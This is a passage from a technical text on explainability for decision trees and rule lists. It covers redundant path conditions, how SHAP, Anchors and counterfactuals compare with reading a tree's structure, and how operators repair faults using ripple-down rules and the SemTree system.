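Izza and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much longer a path can be than the reason for the decision. Suppose a bank holds a payment if it shows any one of ten warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a "yes" means the payment is held, and a "no" leaves the same problem with nine signs. The tree must therefore be a chain of ten tests. A payment that shows only the last sign in the chain gets nine "no" answers and then a "yes", though the "yes" alone is enough to explain the hold. With m signs, this path is m times as long as the explanation. No learning algorithm can avoid this if its tree must classify every case correctly, because the argument holds for any order of the tests.

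The theorem concerns a worst case that is not very hard to read. Most people would see that the nine "no" answers don't matter, because every "yes" in the chain leads to the same decision. The payment tree is much smaller, but its redundant conditions are harder to spot because they depend on what happens in other branches.

To see how common redundancy is in practice, Izza and colleagues used two tools to learn trees from 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI is meant to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. Incremental Tree Induction is an older program. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees contained a redundant condition, compared with 46.9% in the Incremental Tree Induction trees. The rates varied widely between datasets. With Interpretable AI, 86% of the 22 paths for the "car" dataset contained a redundant condition, while none of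 the 61 paths for "pendigits" did.

These are percentages of paths, and some paths handle far more cases than others. Izza and colleagues also report that redundant paths covered 20.1% of all possible combinations of facts for the first tool and 37.7% for the second. Real cases are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of misleading traces an operator sees could be higher or lower.

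The gap between the number of tests on a path and the number of features in its explanations was largest in deep trees. One path in a tree for a thyroid dataset had 40 tests, but its abductive explanations contained only five or six features. Part of this gap may come from repetition, since trees built by Incremental Tree Induction often test the same feature several times on one path, and an explanation includes it only once.

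Izza and colleagues also list 24 trees used as teaching examples in textbooks, surveys and other publications. Every one has at least one redundant path, with redundancy rates from 11% to 80%. Many of these trees are tiny. One predicts whether someone will read a discussion post. It predicts "skips" for long posts and "reads" for short posts that start a new thread. For short follow-ups, it predicts "reads" only if the reader knows the author. A short follow-up by a known author goes through three tests, but the follow-up test is redundant because the tree also predicts "reads" for short posts that start a thread.

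Even trees made as small as possible can have unnecessary tests on their paths. In published trees from algorithms that search for an optimal balance of accuracy and size, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained such tests. In one of these trees, which judges positions in noughts and crosses, only two of the five tests on one path matter. Designers use leaf counts to keep trees readable, but these counts do not measure how many tests are unnecessary.

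Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if that means giving succinct explanations, and *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls the belief that they are interpretable a "misconception". *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that every decision should have a short abductive and a short contrastive explanation, but finds that shallow trees are the only commonly used models that meet this standard. These conclusions are compatible because the full path through a shallow tree is always a short explanation, but it may not be the shortest, and the reader may need help to find a shorter one. None of this work measured how often redundant conditions mislead people. The errors described above for the payment tree are possible, but nobody has counted how often operators make them.

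### Removing the redundant conditions

A program can remove unnecessary conditions quickly. The method that Izza and colleagues describe takes the conditions on a path one at a time and checks whether the decision stays the same without each one. To check a condition, the program sets it aside and walks through the tree from the top. It follows every branch where the tree tests a condition that it has set aside or that was never on the path. Elsewhere it follows only the branch that agrees with the path. If the program can reach a leaf with a different decision, it puts the condition back into the explanation; otherwise it leaves the condition out.

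For the holiday payment, the program first ignores the amount and follows both branches at the top. Above 500 euros, the new merchant leads to "hold". At 500 or less, the card is abroad and the merchant is new, which also leads to "hold", so the amount stays out of the explanation. The program then ignores the merchant as well and reaches leaf 6, a "pass", so the merchant goes back in. Ignoring the location instead leads to leaf 4, also a "pass", so the location goes back in too. The explanation is "card abroad" and "merchant new".

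The program walks the tree once per condition, so its running time is polynomial, growing at most in proportion to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of features. With Interpretable AI, learning a tree took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy from it took 0.06 seconds.

The result can depend on the order in which the program tries the conditions, because one path may have several abductive explanations. In one tree, a path with ten tests had 39 explanations, each with two to four features. Two tools could therefore show an operator different but correct explanations of the same decision. The program may not find the shortest explanation, which is NP-hard to find even for a tree. The method also treats every combination of facts as possible unless someone rules it out, so it may keep a condition that matters only for cases that can't occur. Izza and colleagues give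 a version that accepts rules about impossible combinations.

Contrastive explanations are easier to list, because each one corresponds to a leaf with a different decision. The program compares the case with the path to each such leaf and notes which facts conflict. The holiday payment conflicts with leaf 3 on all three facts, with leaf 4 only on the location, and with leaf 6 only on the merchant. The program then drops any set of facts that contains a smaller one, which leaves two explanations, the location and the merchant. A case can't have more contrastive explanations than the tree has leaves with a different decision.

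Rule lists are harder to explain. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one abductive explanation for a list is NP-hard, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports the same for rule sets. Lists are difficult because each rule depends on the ones before it. Suppose every rule in a long list passes the payment and only the default holds it. Checking whether the list can ever hold a payment means looking for a case that matches none of the rules, which is a logic problem with one constraint per rule. Still, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report that solvers built for such problems explained lists of practical size very efficiently and could usually find every explanation. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) shows that, for trees, lists and sets, some kinds of explanation are prohibitively hard to compute, while others are easy under the right conditions.

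### Why the operator still needs the full path

An operator who wants to edit the tree has to know which path the case took, and this is a good reply to the argument against paths. "Card abroad" and "merchant new" explain the hold, but the payment tree tests each at two nodes. The redundant test on the amount shows which pair of nodes this payment passed through.

The redundant condition also limits how far an edit reaches. Suppose the bank decides to stop holding payments to new merchants abroad, and the operator changes leaf 5 from "hold" to "pass". This changes the decision only for payments of 500 euros or less. Larger ones end at leaf 1, which she can't simply change to "pass" because it also holds payments made at home. She would have to add a test on the location there. If she changes only leaf 5, the amount becomes part of the reason for the decision, since the tree now passes the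 holiday payment at 300 euros but would hold it at 700. A condition is redundant only relative to the rest of the tree, so an edit or automatic revision elsewhere can make it matter.

When the holiday customer complains, the operator should give her the abductive explanation, which is that the bank held the payment because her card was abroad and the shop was new. The contrastive explanations give the operator two answers to check, because the tree would have passed the payment if either had been different. If the database wrongly lists the shop as new, the operator needs to correct the database rather than the tree. If both answers are correct but the bank doesn't want to hold such payments, the operator needs the trace to find the leaf to change.

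## Explanation methods for trees and rules compared with reading the structure

The operator who looked into the holiday payment had to read only one tree with six leaves. Many deployed systems run much larger models. A random forest learns hundreds of trees from different samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Gradient boosting learns small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and adds up their outputs. A person can read any one of these trees but not the whole model, so people usually turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate program computes from the model. These programs also work on a single small tree, where an operator can check the explanations against the tree itself.

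### Shapley scores

The best-known tool of this kind is SHAP, which gives each feature a score for one decision. It uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.

As before, number the facts about a case from 1 to m. Let g(S) be the average decision over all cases that share the facts in S with this one. The score of fact i is

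sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The score is therefore the change in the average output when fact i becomes known, averaged over every order in which the facts could become known, which is how Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe it.

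The tree holds the 300-euro payment abroad to a new merchant. If "hold" counts as 1 and "pass" as 0, and the three conditions are independent and equally likely to be true or false, the tree holds half of all payments, so the baseline is 1/2. Learning that the amount is not over 500 euros lowers the average by 1/4 if this fact comes first or second. If it comes last, it changes nothing because the other two facts already determine the decision. The amount comes last in two of the six orders, so its score is (4 × −1/4 + 2 × 0) / 6, or −1/6. Learning that the merchant is new raises the average by 1/4 if it comes first or second and by 1/2 if it comes last, which gives +1/3. The location also gets +1/3. The baseline and the three scores add up to 1, the value for "hold".

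An operator cannot tell from these scores which node to edit. The payment tree tests the merchant at two nodes and the location at two, but each condition has only one score. If retraining produced a tree that tested the merchant first but made the same decisions, the scores would stay the same, while the leaf that the operator needs to change would be in a different place. Two payments that reach the same leaf can also have different scores. A 700-euro payment to a new merchant ends at leaf 1 whether the card is at home or abroad. With the card at home, the scores are +1/3 for the amount, +1/3 for the merchant and −1/6 for the location. With the card abroad, all three are +1/6.

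The scores also depend on which cases go into the averages. Suppose that only one payment in ten is made abroad and nothing else changes. For the holiday payment, the baseline falls to 0.3 and the scores become −0.2 for the amount, +0.3 for the merchant and +0.6 for the location. The location's score is now twice the merchant's, although the tree is the same. An operator therefore can't conclude from a changed score that an updater has revised anything.

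### What TreeSHAP costs and which faults it finds

Calculating the scores directly means computing an average for every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues describe in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), avoids this by working down each tree and tracking what proportion of the sets would reach each leaf. When a model sums the outputs of several trees, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in each tree.

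The running time grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the depth. One of Lundberg and colleagues' models, which predicts the risk of death from 79 features, has 6,765 trees with a depth of at most four. TLD² is therefore at most about 1.7 million, compared with about 6 × 10²³ possible sets of features. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces D² to D.

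An earlier method, which takes less computation, follows the decision path and credits each test with the change it makes to the average prediction. For the holiday payment, it gives −1/4 to the amount, +1/4 to the location and +1/2 to the merchant. The merchant gets twice as much as the location only because the tree tests it last. Lundberg and colleagues show that this bias is general, and averaging over all orders of the features removes it.

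TreeSHAP has two versions. The path-dependent version estimates its averages from how the training cases divided at each node, while the interventional version fills in missing features from a reference dataset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they give different scores whenever features are correlated. This matters for faults like the one in the Pong program, which tested the opponent's position instead of the ball's. To find such a fault, an operator needs to know which inputs the program uses, and the interventional version is better for this because it breaks the correlation between the two positions.

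TreeSHAP is most convincing as a debugging aid when it explains a model's error instead of its output. Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted trees on a year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then ran the model on the next three years of records. Two thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the part of the error that TreeSHAP assigned to room 6 changed clearly when the swap began. They also found two problems they had not planted. A temporary configuration fault in the records affected the general anaesthesia feature, and a feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, slowly went from improving the predictions to worsening them as new technology and staffing changed procedure times.

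The renamed bakery is a similar fault, because the tree is intact but an upstream component has started to return wrong answers. An operator might well find the fault from a plot of the error assigned to "merchant new", but she would need to know which payments were really fraudulent and to look at the right plot. The hospital data had 2,185 features, and the researchers already knew which one to check for the swapped rooms.

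### Surrogate trees and extracted rules

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the original. To build one for a forest, a program records the forest's decisions on many cases and learns a small tree from them, much as VIPER learns a tree from a network's moves. This takes little more computation than running the forest on those cases and learning one tree. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate and the original agree.

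The rule "hold if the merchant is new" is a very small surrogate for the payment tree. It agrees with the tree on six of the eight combinations, so its fidelity is 75%. It wrongly passes large payments abroad to known merchants and wrongly holds small payments at home to new ones. Even a surrogate with much higher fidelity can disagree with the model on many of the cases that matter most. If 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent and the surrogate agrees with the forest on 95% of the payments, the 50 disagreements could include half of the frauds.

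A surrogate can reveal that a forest follows a broad, unwelcome pattern, but it is poor evidence about the details. In Pong, for example, the opponent's position and the ball's were almost perfectly correlated, so a surrogate could test either one and imitate the original equally well. Editing the surrogate also doesn't change the forest. The bank could run the surrogate instead, as people do with VIPER's trees, but then the surrogate would be the model to inspect and repair, and its errors would affect the bank's decisions.

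Other programs take their rules from the forest itself. Every path from root to leaf is a rule, so a forest of 300 trees with 32 leaves each contains 9,600 rules. An extraction program ranks them, for instance by how many cases they cover and how often they are right, and keeps a handful. Each extracted rule has only one tree's vote, and the other 299 trees can outvote it, so an operator who corrects the rule in its tree may not change any decision.

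LIME, a widely used method from 2016, fits a simple model to a more complex model's behaviour near one case. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes an experiment in which online workers looked at LIME's scores for the words in ten classified texts. The workers marked words that should not have mattered, and the researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier did better on new data after each of three rounds. However, the workers' corrections reached the model only through retraining, which may change other decisions.

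Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also identify a trade-off that applies to trees. Explanations of a whole model can be too coarse to reveal a subtle bug, while explanations of single decisions take a lot of effort to inspect one by one.

### Anchors

Anchors, a method from 2018, explains a decision with an if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same decision. Its precision is the share of cases matching the rule that get this decision:

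precision(A) = P( κ(z) = κ(v) given that z satisfies A ).

The program generates altered versions of the case in question that still satisfy the rule and runs the model on each. It adds conditions until the results show with enough confidence that the rule's precision exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. Among the rules that qualify, it favors those with wide coverage, meaning that they match a large share of all cases. The computation needed depends mainly on how many times the program has to run the model.

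If all combinations are again equally likely, "merchant new" alone has a precision of 75% for the holiday payment. Adding "card abroad" raises the precision to 100%, with a coverage of 25%. These are the same two facts as in the abductive explanation, but the match depends on the sample. If the bank issues a card for travellers, with nine in ten payments made abroad and half over 500 euros, "merchant new" has a precision of 95%, because the only exceptions are small payments at home. With a threshold of 90%, the program could stop at "merchant new", and an operator could conclude that the location plays no part.

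Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) warn in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that rules from Anchors may be unsound. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a stricter approach in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, which accepts a rule only if no case in a fixed sample breaks it. A program can check this quickly, but the rule may still fail outside the sample.

A rule from Anchors can help an operator notice a fault. If it gives "merchant new" as a reason for holding a payment to the renamed bakery, she knows which condition to question. But the rule doesn't show which node tested that condition, or whether the error is in the tree or the database.

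### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of the case that gets a different decision, with the alteration as small as possible. In symbols, the program looks for the x that

minimises d(v, x) subject to κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

where d is some measure of distance between two cases. A contrastive explanation names the facts that would have to change, while a counterfactual also gives their new values. Which counterfactual comes first depends on the choice of d.

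That choice can mislead an operator. The 700-euro wedding cake payment, made at home to a merchant wrongly marked as new, has two simple counterfactuals. The tree would have passed it if the amount had been 500 euros, or if the merchant had been known. If a difference of 200 euros is smaller under d than a change of merchant status, a tool that shows only the nearest counterfactual will show the amount. The operator might then raise the threshold to 700 euros, which would release the payment but leave the database uncorrected. If the tool showed both counterfactuals, she would have good reason to check whether the bakery was really new.

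Finding counterfactuals in a single tree takes little computation. A program can go through the leaves with a different decision, as Izza and colleagues do for contrastive explanations, and work out the smallest change that reaches each one. In a forest, the decision depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree. With 300 trees of 32 leaves there are up to 32³⁰⁰ combinations, though most are impossible because their conditions conflict. Programs therefore often search by trial and error, and may return a counterfactual that changes the decision but is not the nearest.

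### Whether post hoc explanations mislead

Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop the rule lists described earlier, has urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes and then replies to her main argument, that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reports two more of her points: that explanations highlighting the relevant inputs may not show how the model used them, and that complex models perform little better than readable ones on structured data with meaningful features.

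Rudin's main argument works well against surrogates, which are meant to stand in for the model but can't be simpler without differing from it. It works less well against explanations that claim less. For example, the explanation that "card abroad" and "merchant new" guarantee that the tree holds the payment is entirely true, though it describes only a small part of the tree.

Marques-Silva and his colleagues object to Shapley scores on other grounds. They accept that a program can calculate the scores exactly but argue that even exact scores mislead. In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, a tree predicts a number from two yes/no features. If the first feature is true, the output is 1. If it is false, the output is 3/2 when the second feature is true and −1/2 when the second is false. When both features are true, the first alone guarantees the output of 1 and the second makes no difference,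 yet the first gets a score of 0 and the second gets 1/4.

This odd result occurs because two changes in the average output cancel out. The average over all cases is 3/4. Learning the first feature before the second raises the average to 1, while learning it after the second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. An operator who trusted the scores would look for a fault in the only test that this case did not depend on.

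Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features to find out how common such problems are. The payment tree has the mildest problem in their list, because the amount gets a score of −1/6 although it is irrelevant to the hold.

| Problem | Functions where it occurs for at least one case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
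| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant feature gets a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature gets the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The shares in the last column, derived from the paper's counts, are much lower and are a better guide to how often an operator would meet each problem. They are still rough, because most of the 65,534 functions are arbitrary patterns that no one would learn from real data.

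*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that the scores were never meant to measure logical relevance, because a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still score zero. Early advocates had promised that the scores would reflect any effect a feature had. The defence is stronger for the holiday payment, where the amount's negative score correctly reflects that the tree holds small payments less often than large ones. That score misleads only a reader who takes it for part of the reason for the hold.

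The critics have also proposed a correction in *The Explanation Game* (2025), which attributes the problem to the averages rather than to Shapley's way of dividing credit. The correction replaces g(S) with 1 if the facts in S are sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. For the holiday payment, this gives 0 to the amount and 1/2 to each of the other two conditions. The result agrees with the abductive explanation, but it still doesn't identify a node.

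Létoffé and colleagues compared feature rankings from corrected scores with those from the SHAP tool, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. For single decision trees, the average overlap was 0.84 on one dataset and about 0.70 on the other, though both datasets have few features, which makes a high overlap easier to get. For boosted trees, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.43. The researchers conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which does not fit the single-tree results. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may come from approximation, because the comparison used SHAP's general-purpose methods and not TreeSHAP.

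The best practical argument for post hoc methods is that nobody can read a large forest. The mortality model has 6,765 trees with up to 16 leaves each, or as many as 108,240 leaves in total, and the trace of one prediction contains 6,765 paths. Lundberg and colleagues report that boosted trees were more accurate than linear models and neural networks on all three of their medical datasets. But they did not test small individual trees or rule lists, so their results don't show whether a readable model could have been as accurate, which Rudin's argument depends on.

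*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues for refining and validating post hoc explanations instead of abandoning them for if-then rules, much as scientists manage their own biases without giving up expert judgement. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes the debate as still open. For somebody repairing a system, a score adds little to the trace and the abductive explanation if the model is small enough to read. In a larger model, a score that singles out a suspicious feature is a useful lead, provided somebody then tests it against the model's behaviour.

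### Explanations that run alongside a changing model

All of these methods describe a model at one moment, and an online learner may have changed it by the next. *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) updates its explanation with every new case. It measures how much each feature reduces the model's overall error, so it does not explain single decisions.

When a case arrives, the program puts the features in a random order and reveals them to the current model one at a time, filling in the hidden ones from a small store of recent cases. It records the reduction in error that each feature brings, written Δ, and updates the feature's importance:

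new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × Δ.

The number α determines how quickly older payments lose their influence on the importance value. Suppose "merchant new" has an importance of 0.20 when the merchant database goes wrong, and the condition then makes predictions worse, with an average Δ of −0.10. Its importance falls below zero after about 110 payments if α is 0.01, and after about 1,100 if α is 0.001. A smaller α gives steadier values but a later warning.

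Muschalik and colleagues tested iSAGE on a stream of electricity-market data in which one price feature had no values for roughly the first 20,000 records. The importance scores showed the model starting to use the feature once values appeared, which a plot of overall performance would not have shown. In a simulated water network, the scores made a faulty pressure sensor easy to identify. The researchers also built streams with known importance values and compared iSAGE with recalculating the scores over the last 1,000 cases. When the data changed often, iSAGE's mean squared error was 0.038, while recalculation's was 0.420 with 20 times as many runs of the model. Recalculation sometimes reached the correct values sooner, but it was much less accurate while the data were changing.

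The method needs the correct answer for each case, and a bank may not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent. It also doesn't separate the effect of one feature from its interactions with others. Muschalik and colleagues say that researchers still need to test how people use such explanations. They mention a related method that detects change partly by monitoring SHAP's baseline, the figure that fell from 0.5 to 0.3 when fewer customers paid abroad. As in that example, the baseline can set off an alarm when the customers have changed but the tree has not.

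The table compares all of these methods with reading the structure and its traces.

| Method | Exactness | Locating a fault | Accepting an edit | After a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Exact, apart from the reader's own mistakes | Finds the node or leaf; finds upstream faults only if the trace records where answers came from | Yes | New traces are correct at once, but the operator must read the structure again |
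| TreeSHAP | Exact for its own definition, but dependent on the cases averaged | Points to a feature, sometimes an irrelevant one | No | Needs recalculating; may not reveal a change of form that leaves decisions alone |
| Surrogate tree | Approximate | Suggests broad patterns that the model may not contain | Only if it replaces the model | Describes the old model until a program trains a new surrogate |
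| Extracted rules | Real paths, but a small selection | Finds paths that other trees may outvote | Only path by path, often without effect | Needs a new extraction |
| Anchors | Correct for most sampled cases | Names conditions but no node | No | Old rules may no longer hold |
| Counterfactuals | Exact for one tree, often approximate for a forest | Names changes that would alter the decision | No | Old counterfactuals may no longer work |
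| iSAGE | Running estimate | Points to a feature whose usefulness has changed | No | Updates itself after a delay that depends on α |

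## Repairing a fault in the structure

After using a trace to find where a decision went wrong, the operator has to choose what to change. The wedding cake payment required a correction to the merchant database, but other faults require a change to the tree itself.

### Where the repair belongs

| Fault | Example from the bank | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a condition | The database marks the renamed bakery as new | Correct whatever supplied the answer |
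| Ambiguous condition | "Merchant new" could mean new to the bank or new to this customer | Write a definition |
| Wrong threshold | Thieves have learned to spend 490 euros at a time | Change the number |
| Missing exception | The customer had told the bank about her trip, but no condition asks about that | Add a condition where the case ended |
| Wrong order or branch | In the rule list, "if the merchant is new, hold" stands above the rule that passes small payments at home | Move the rule, or reconnect the branch |
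| Wrong leaf | Leaf 6 reads "hold", though only one condition is true there | Change the decision at the leaf |

It makes sense to check the answers in the trace first, because if one of them is false, any edit to the tree would be in the wrong place. If they all seem true, the operator can ask whether a colleague would read each condition the same way before looking at thresholds and branches. A missing exception is the hardest fault to find this way, because the trace can be correct and still omit the relevant fact. Every line in the holiday payment's trace is correct, but it doesn't include the customer's message about her trip, which should have affected the decision.

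One complaint may also fit two faults. If leaf 5 wrongly holds a holidaymaker's payment, perhaps the leaf's label should be "pass", or perhaps the leaf needs an exception for travellers. To find out which, the operator has to look at other payments that ended at leaf 5.

### How far an edit reaches

An edit to a tree can affect only the cases that reach the edited point. If 1,000 payments are split evenly among the eight combinations of answers, leaf 5 receives 125 of them and leaf 1 receives 250, but all 1,000 go through the root, which tests the amount. Changing leaf 5 to "pass" therefore changes exactly 125 decisions, while replacing the root test could change any of the 1,000.

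Moving the root's threshold has a smaller effect than replacing the test, but the effect is harder to foresee. Suppose 80 of the payments are for between 500 and 600 euros, 20 for each combination of merchant and location. Raising the threshold to 600 sends all 80 down the other half of the tree. The tree now passes 40 payments it used to hold, 20 made at home to new merchants and 20 made abroad to known ones. The other 40 get the same decision as before, but from a different leaf.

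Redefining a condition can affect nearly as many cases as editing the root. If the bank decides that a merchant counts as new for 90 days instead of 30, the operator changes one line. But the tree tests this condition at two nodes, and 750 of the 1,000 payments pass through one of them.

Edits also interact. Suppose the operator changes leaf 5 to "pass" in May, to help customers with small holiday purchases, and a colleague raises the threshold to 1,000 euros in June. A 700-euro payment to a new merchant abroad then moves from leaf 1 to leaf 5, which now passes it. The payment has all three of the bank's original warning signs, and neither person meant to let such payments through.

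Replaying past cases after every edit can catch this. A program runs the old and new versions of the tree on stored cases and lists every case whose decision changed. A replay in May would have shown only small payments. The June replay would have had to compare the new tree with the tree as it stood after the May edit, and it would have listed a payment like the 700-euro one if the bank had stored one.

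A replay shows which decisions changed, but someone still has to judge which changes are right. It also covers only situations that have already occurred. If the repair changed an upstream component, the program must fetch the answers again, because reusing the stored answer "merchant new: yes" would reproduce the bakery's fault.

### Adding exceptions instead of editing rules

Ripple-down rules, a method that Paul Compton and colleagues developed in Sydney in the late 1980s, limit the effects of each repair. The method was a response to problems with Garvan-ES1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests in a hospital from 1984. Gaines and Compton write in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that the program had about 650 rules and had become difficult to maintain, because a small change to one rule could have large effects elsewhere.

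A ripple-down rule has conditions, a conclusion and up to two links. If the conditions hold, the program follows the "if true" link to look for an exception. If they don't, it follows the "if false" link to an alternative. The last rule whose conditions held supplies the conclusion. The top rule is a default that always holds, and in the thyroid system its conclusion is "no thyroid disorder".

Gaines and Compton work through a correction. A patient has low readings on two thyroid measures, which satisfies a rule for diagnosis 32 in the system's numbered list. That rule has an exception for patients who also have high TSH, a hormone that controls the thyroid. This patient has high TSH, so the program gives the exception's conclusion, diagnosis 11. The expert says the diagnosis should be 15.

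The program then retrieves the case that led someone to write the TSH rule, known as the rule's cornerstone case, and lists the differences between that patient and the new one. One difference is that the new patient is recorded as sick and the earlier one is not. The expert picks this difference, and the program attaches a new rule, "if sick, diagnosis 15", as an exception to the TSH rule. The earlier patient still gets diagnosis 11, because the new condition is false for her. The new patient's case becomes the new rule's cornerstone case.

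This correction can change the diagnosis only for patients who would otherwise have ended at the TSH rule. Editing the TSH rule directly would have wider effects. If the expert narrowed it to patients who are not sick, the sick patients would fall back to the rule above it and get diagnosis 32, so the expert would also have to consider the higher rule's cases.

In strict versions of the method, nobody deletes or changes an existing rule. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) quotes the inventors' requirement that all the cornerstone cases be checked after every change to the rule set, so each repair includes a small replay of those cases.

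The check misses some errors because the system stores only the cases that once needed a correction. Kang, Preston and Compton measured this effect in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. Their simulated experts were programs that chose conditions with the help of rules learned from the whole dataset. When the researchers reran all earlier cases through the growing rule base, it got some wrong that it had previously decided correctly or that had been given their own rule. The error rate on earlier cases stayed well below the rate on new ones. A bank that logs every payment could replay many more cases than the cornerstones and catch more of these errors.

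Kang and colleagues tested a version of the method that can give several conclusions for one case. In this version, a new rule may have to exclude many stored cases rather than just one. The simulated experts usually excluded them after comparing the new case with two to seven stored ones, even though the researchers placed every new rule at the top, where the most cases could reach it.

### The record of PEIRS, and what exceptions cost

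The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments for doctors on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, it ran for about four years from 1991. A trainee pathologist built about 200 rules before it went into use and kept adding more until there were about 2,000. The laboratory issued some 500 reports a day. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked those comments. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases.

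Nine in ten of the rules therefore came from someone repairing a running system. *Ripple down rules*, an early paper on PEIRS, calls this "the minor daily task" of correcting wrong interpretations. Later commercial systems have a similar record. The builders of one rule base with 3,000 rules spent about 28 hours adding rules in its first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. These figures come from people close to the technology, and the appendix discloses that Compton owns a small share of the company that sells it. Rebuilding Garvan-ES1 with ripple-down rules raised the pace of adding rules from about two a day to ten an hour, but part of that gain may have come from already knowing the system's diagnoses and cases.

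A rule base keeps growing if rules are added but never deleted. Experts wrote 550 ripple-down rules by hand to cover 9,514 thyroid cases, while a learning algorithm needed only 174 for the same cases. The experts' rules were shorter, so the gap in total conditions is narrower, at 731 against 478. Gaines and Compton explain that the expert reacts to one wrong case at a time, while the algorithm can analyse all the relevant cases together.

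Experts may also have to make the same correction several times. Suppose the bank adds an exception at leaf 5 that passes a payment if the customer has told the bank about her trip. She then pays 700 euros at a hotel abroad. The payment ends at leaf 1 if the hotel is new to the database and at leaf 2 otherwise. Neither leaf has the exception, so the bank needs three patches for one policy, and the patch at leaf 1 must also test the location. Richards reports that commercial versions can automatically copy a patch to other rules that would make the same mistake.

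Patches can also leave a rule that classifies cases correctly but defines a category oddly. In a toy example from Richards, an expert writes a rule that any animal with black spots is a leopard. When a spotted toad turns up, he adds an exception for animals with short back legs. The system now gets both animals right, but it defines a leopard as an animal with black spots and without short back legs.

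Ripple-down rules make single faults easy to repair but make the rule base somewhat harder to read. The largest rule base in use has about 16,000 rules. An expert can correct it using only the rule that fired, the stored cases and the list of differences, but nobody could read all 16,000 rules and predict what the system will do.

### Repairing a single question in SemTree

The thyroid rules take each laboratory reading as given, so an exception can only work around a wrong one. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026, preprint) describes a system in which a tree combines answers to plain-language questions into a decision, and people can correct the answers too. The system stores the questions, the answers and the tree separately, so an operator can reword an ambiguous question, correct a wrong answer or fix a faulty branch without changing the other two.

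Each question comes with written criteria for answering Yes, No or Unknown. A separate model, the judge, reads the case, chooses an answer and gives a probability for each option. The program that builds the tree looks at the judge's actual answers on past cases and puts the question with the largest information gain at each node:

IG(q) = H(S) − Σₐ ( |Sₐ| / |S| ) × H(Sₐ).

Here S is the set of cases that reach the node, and Sₐ is the subset for which the judge answered a to question q. H is entropy, which measures how mixed the outcomes are, as Gini impurity does, but its maximum for two outcomes is 1 instead of one half.

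Suppose 100 product listings reach a node and 50 of them break a rule, so the entropy is 1. The judge answers Yes for 40 listings, of which 36 break the rule; No for 40, of which 4 break it; and Unknown for 20, of which 10 break it. The three groups have entropies of about 0.47, 0.47 and 1, with a weighted average of about 0.575, so the gain is about 0.425. The tree depends on how the judge tends to answer as well as on the questions, so it may work badly with a different judge.

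The Unknown branch separates a false condition from one that the available information doesn't settle. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a rule requires people new to tax credits to order a claim form. A user asks whether she needs the form but has said only where she lives. When asked whether her account confirms a required condition, the judge answers Unknown instead of having to guess Yes or No, and the tree then leads to a request for more information.

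### An exemption that fired at 0.51

Gao and colleagues also tested SemTree on Chinese shopping listings. One clause of the policy forbids explicit claims that a product makes people taller, but exempts claims about the development of minors. SemTree applies this clause with a claim node, which checks whether the listing promises extra height, and an exemption node, which checks whether the promise concerns minors.

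One listing advertised a seaweed calcium supplement as a height-growth product. The dataset labels it a violation of the clause, but SemTree found no violation. The trace shows that this happened because the judge, which had correctly answered Yes at the claim node, also answered Yes at the exemption node, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing mentions no child, teenager or age.

To repair the decision, a reviewer opens the exemption node, changes the answer to No, copies a supporting phrase from the listing and saves. SemTree immediately replays the case and reports the violation. If the corrected path leads to a question that the judge has not yet answered for this listing, the program prompts the reviewer to answer it. The policy's other five clauses do not change. One of them still reports a false violation, so the reviewer knows to check that clause next.

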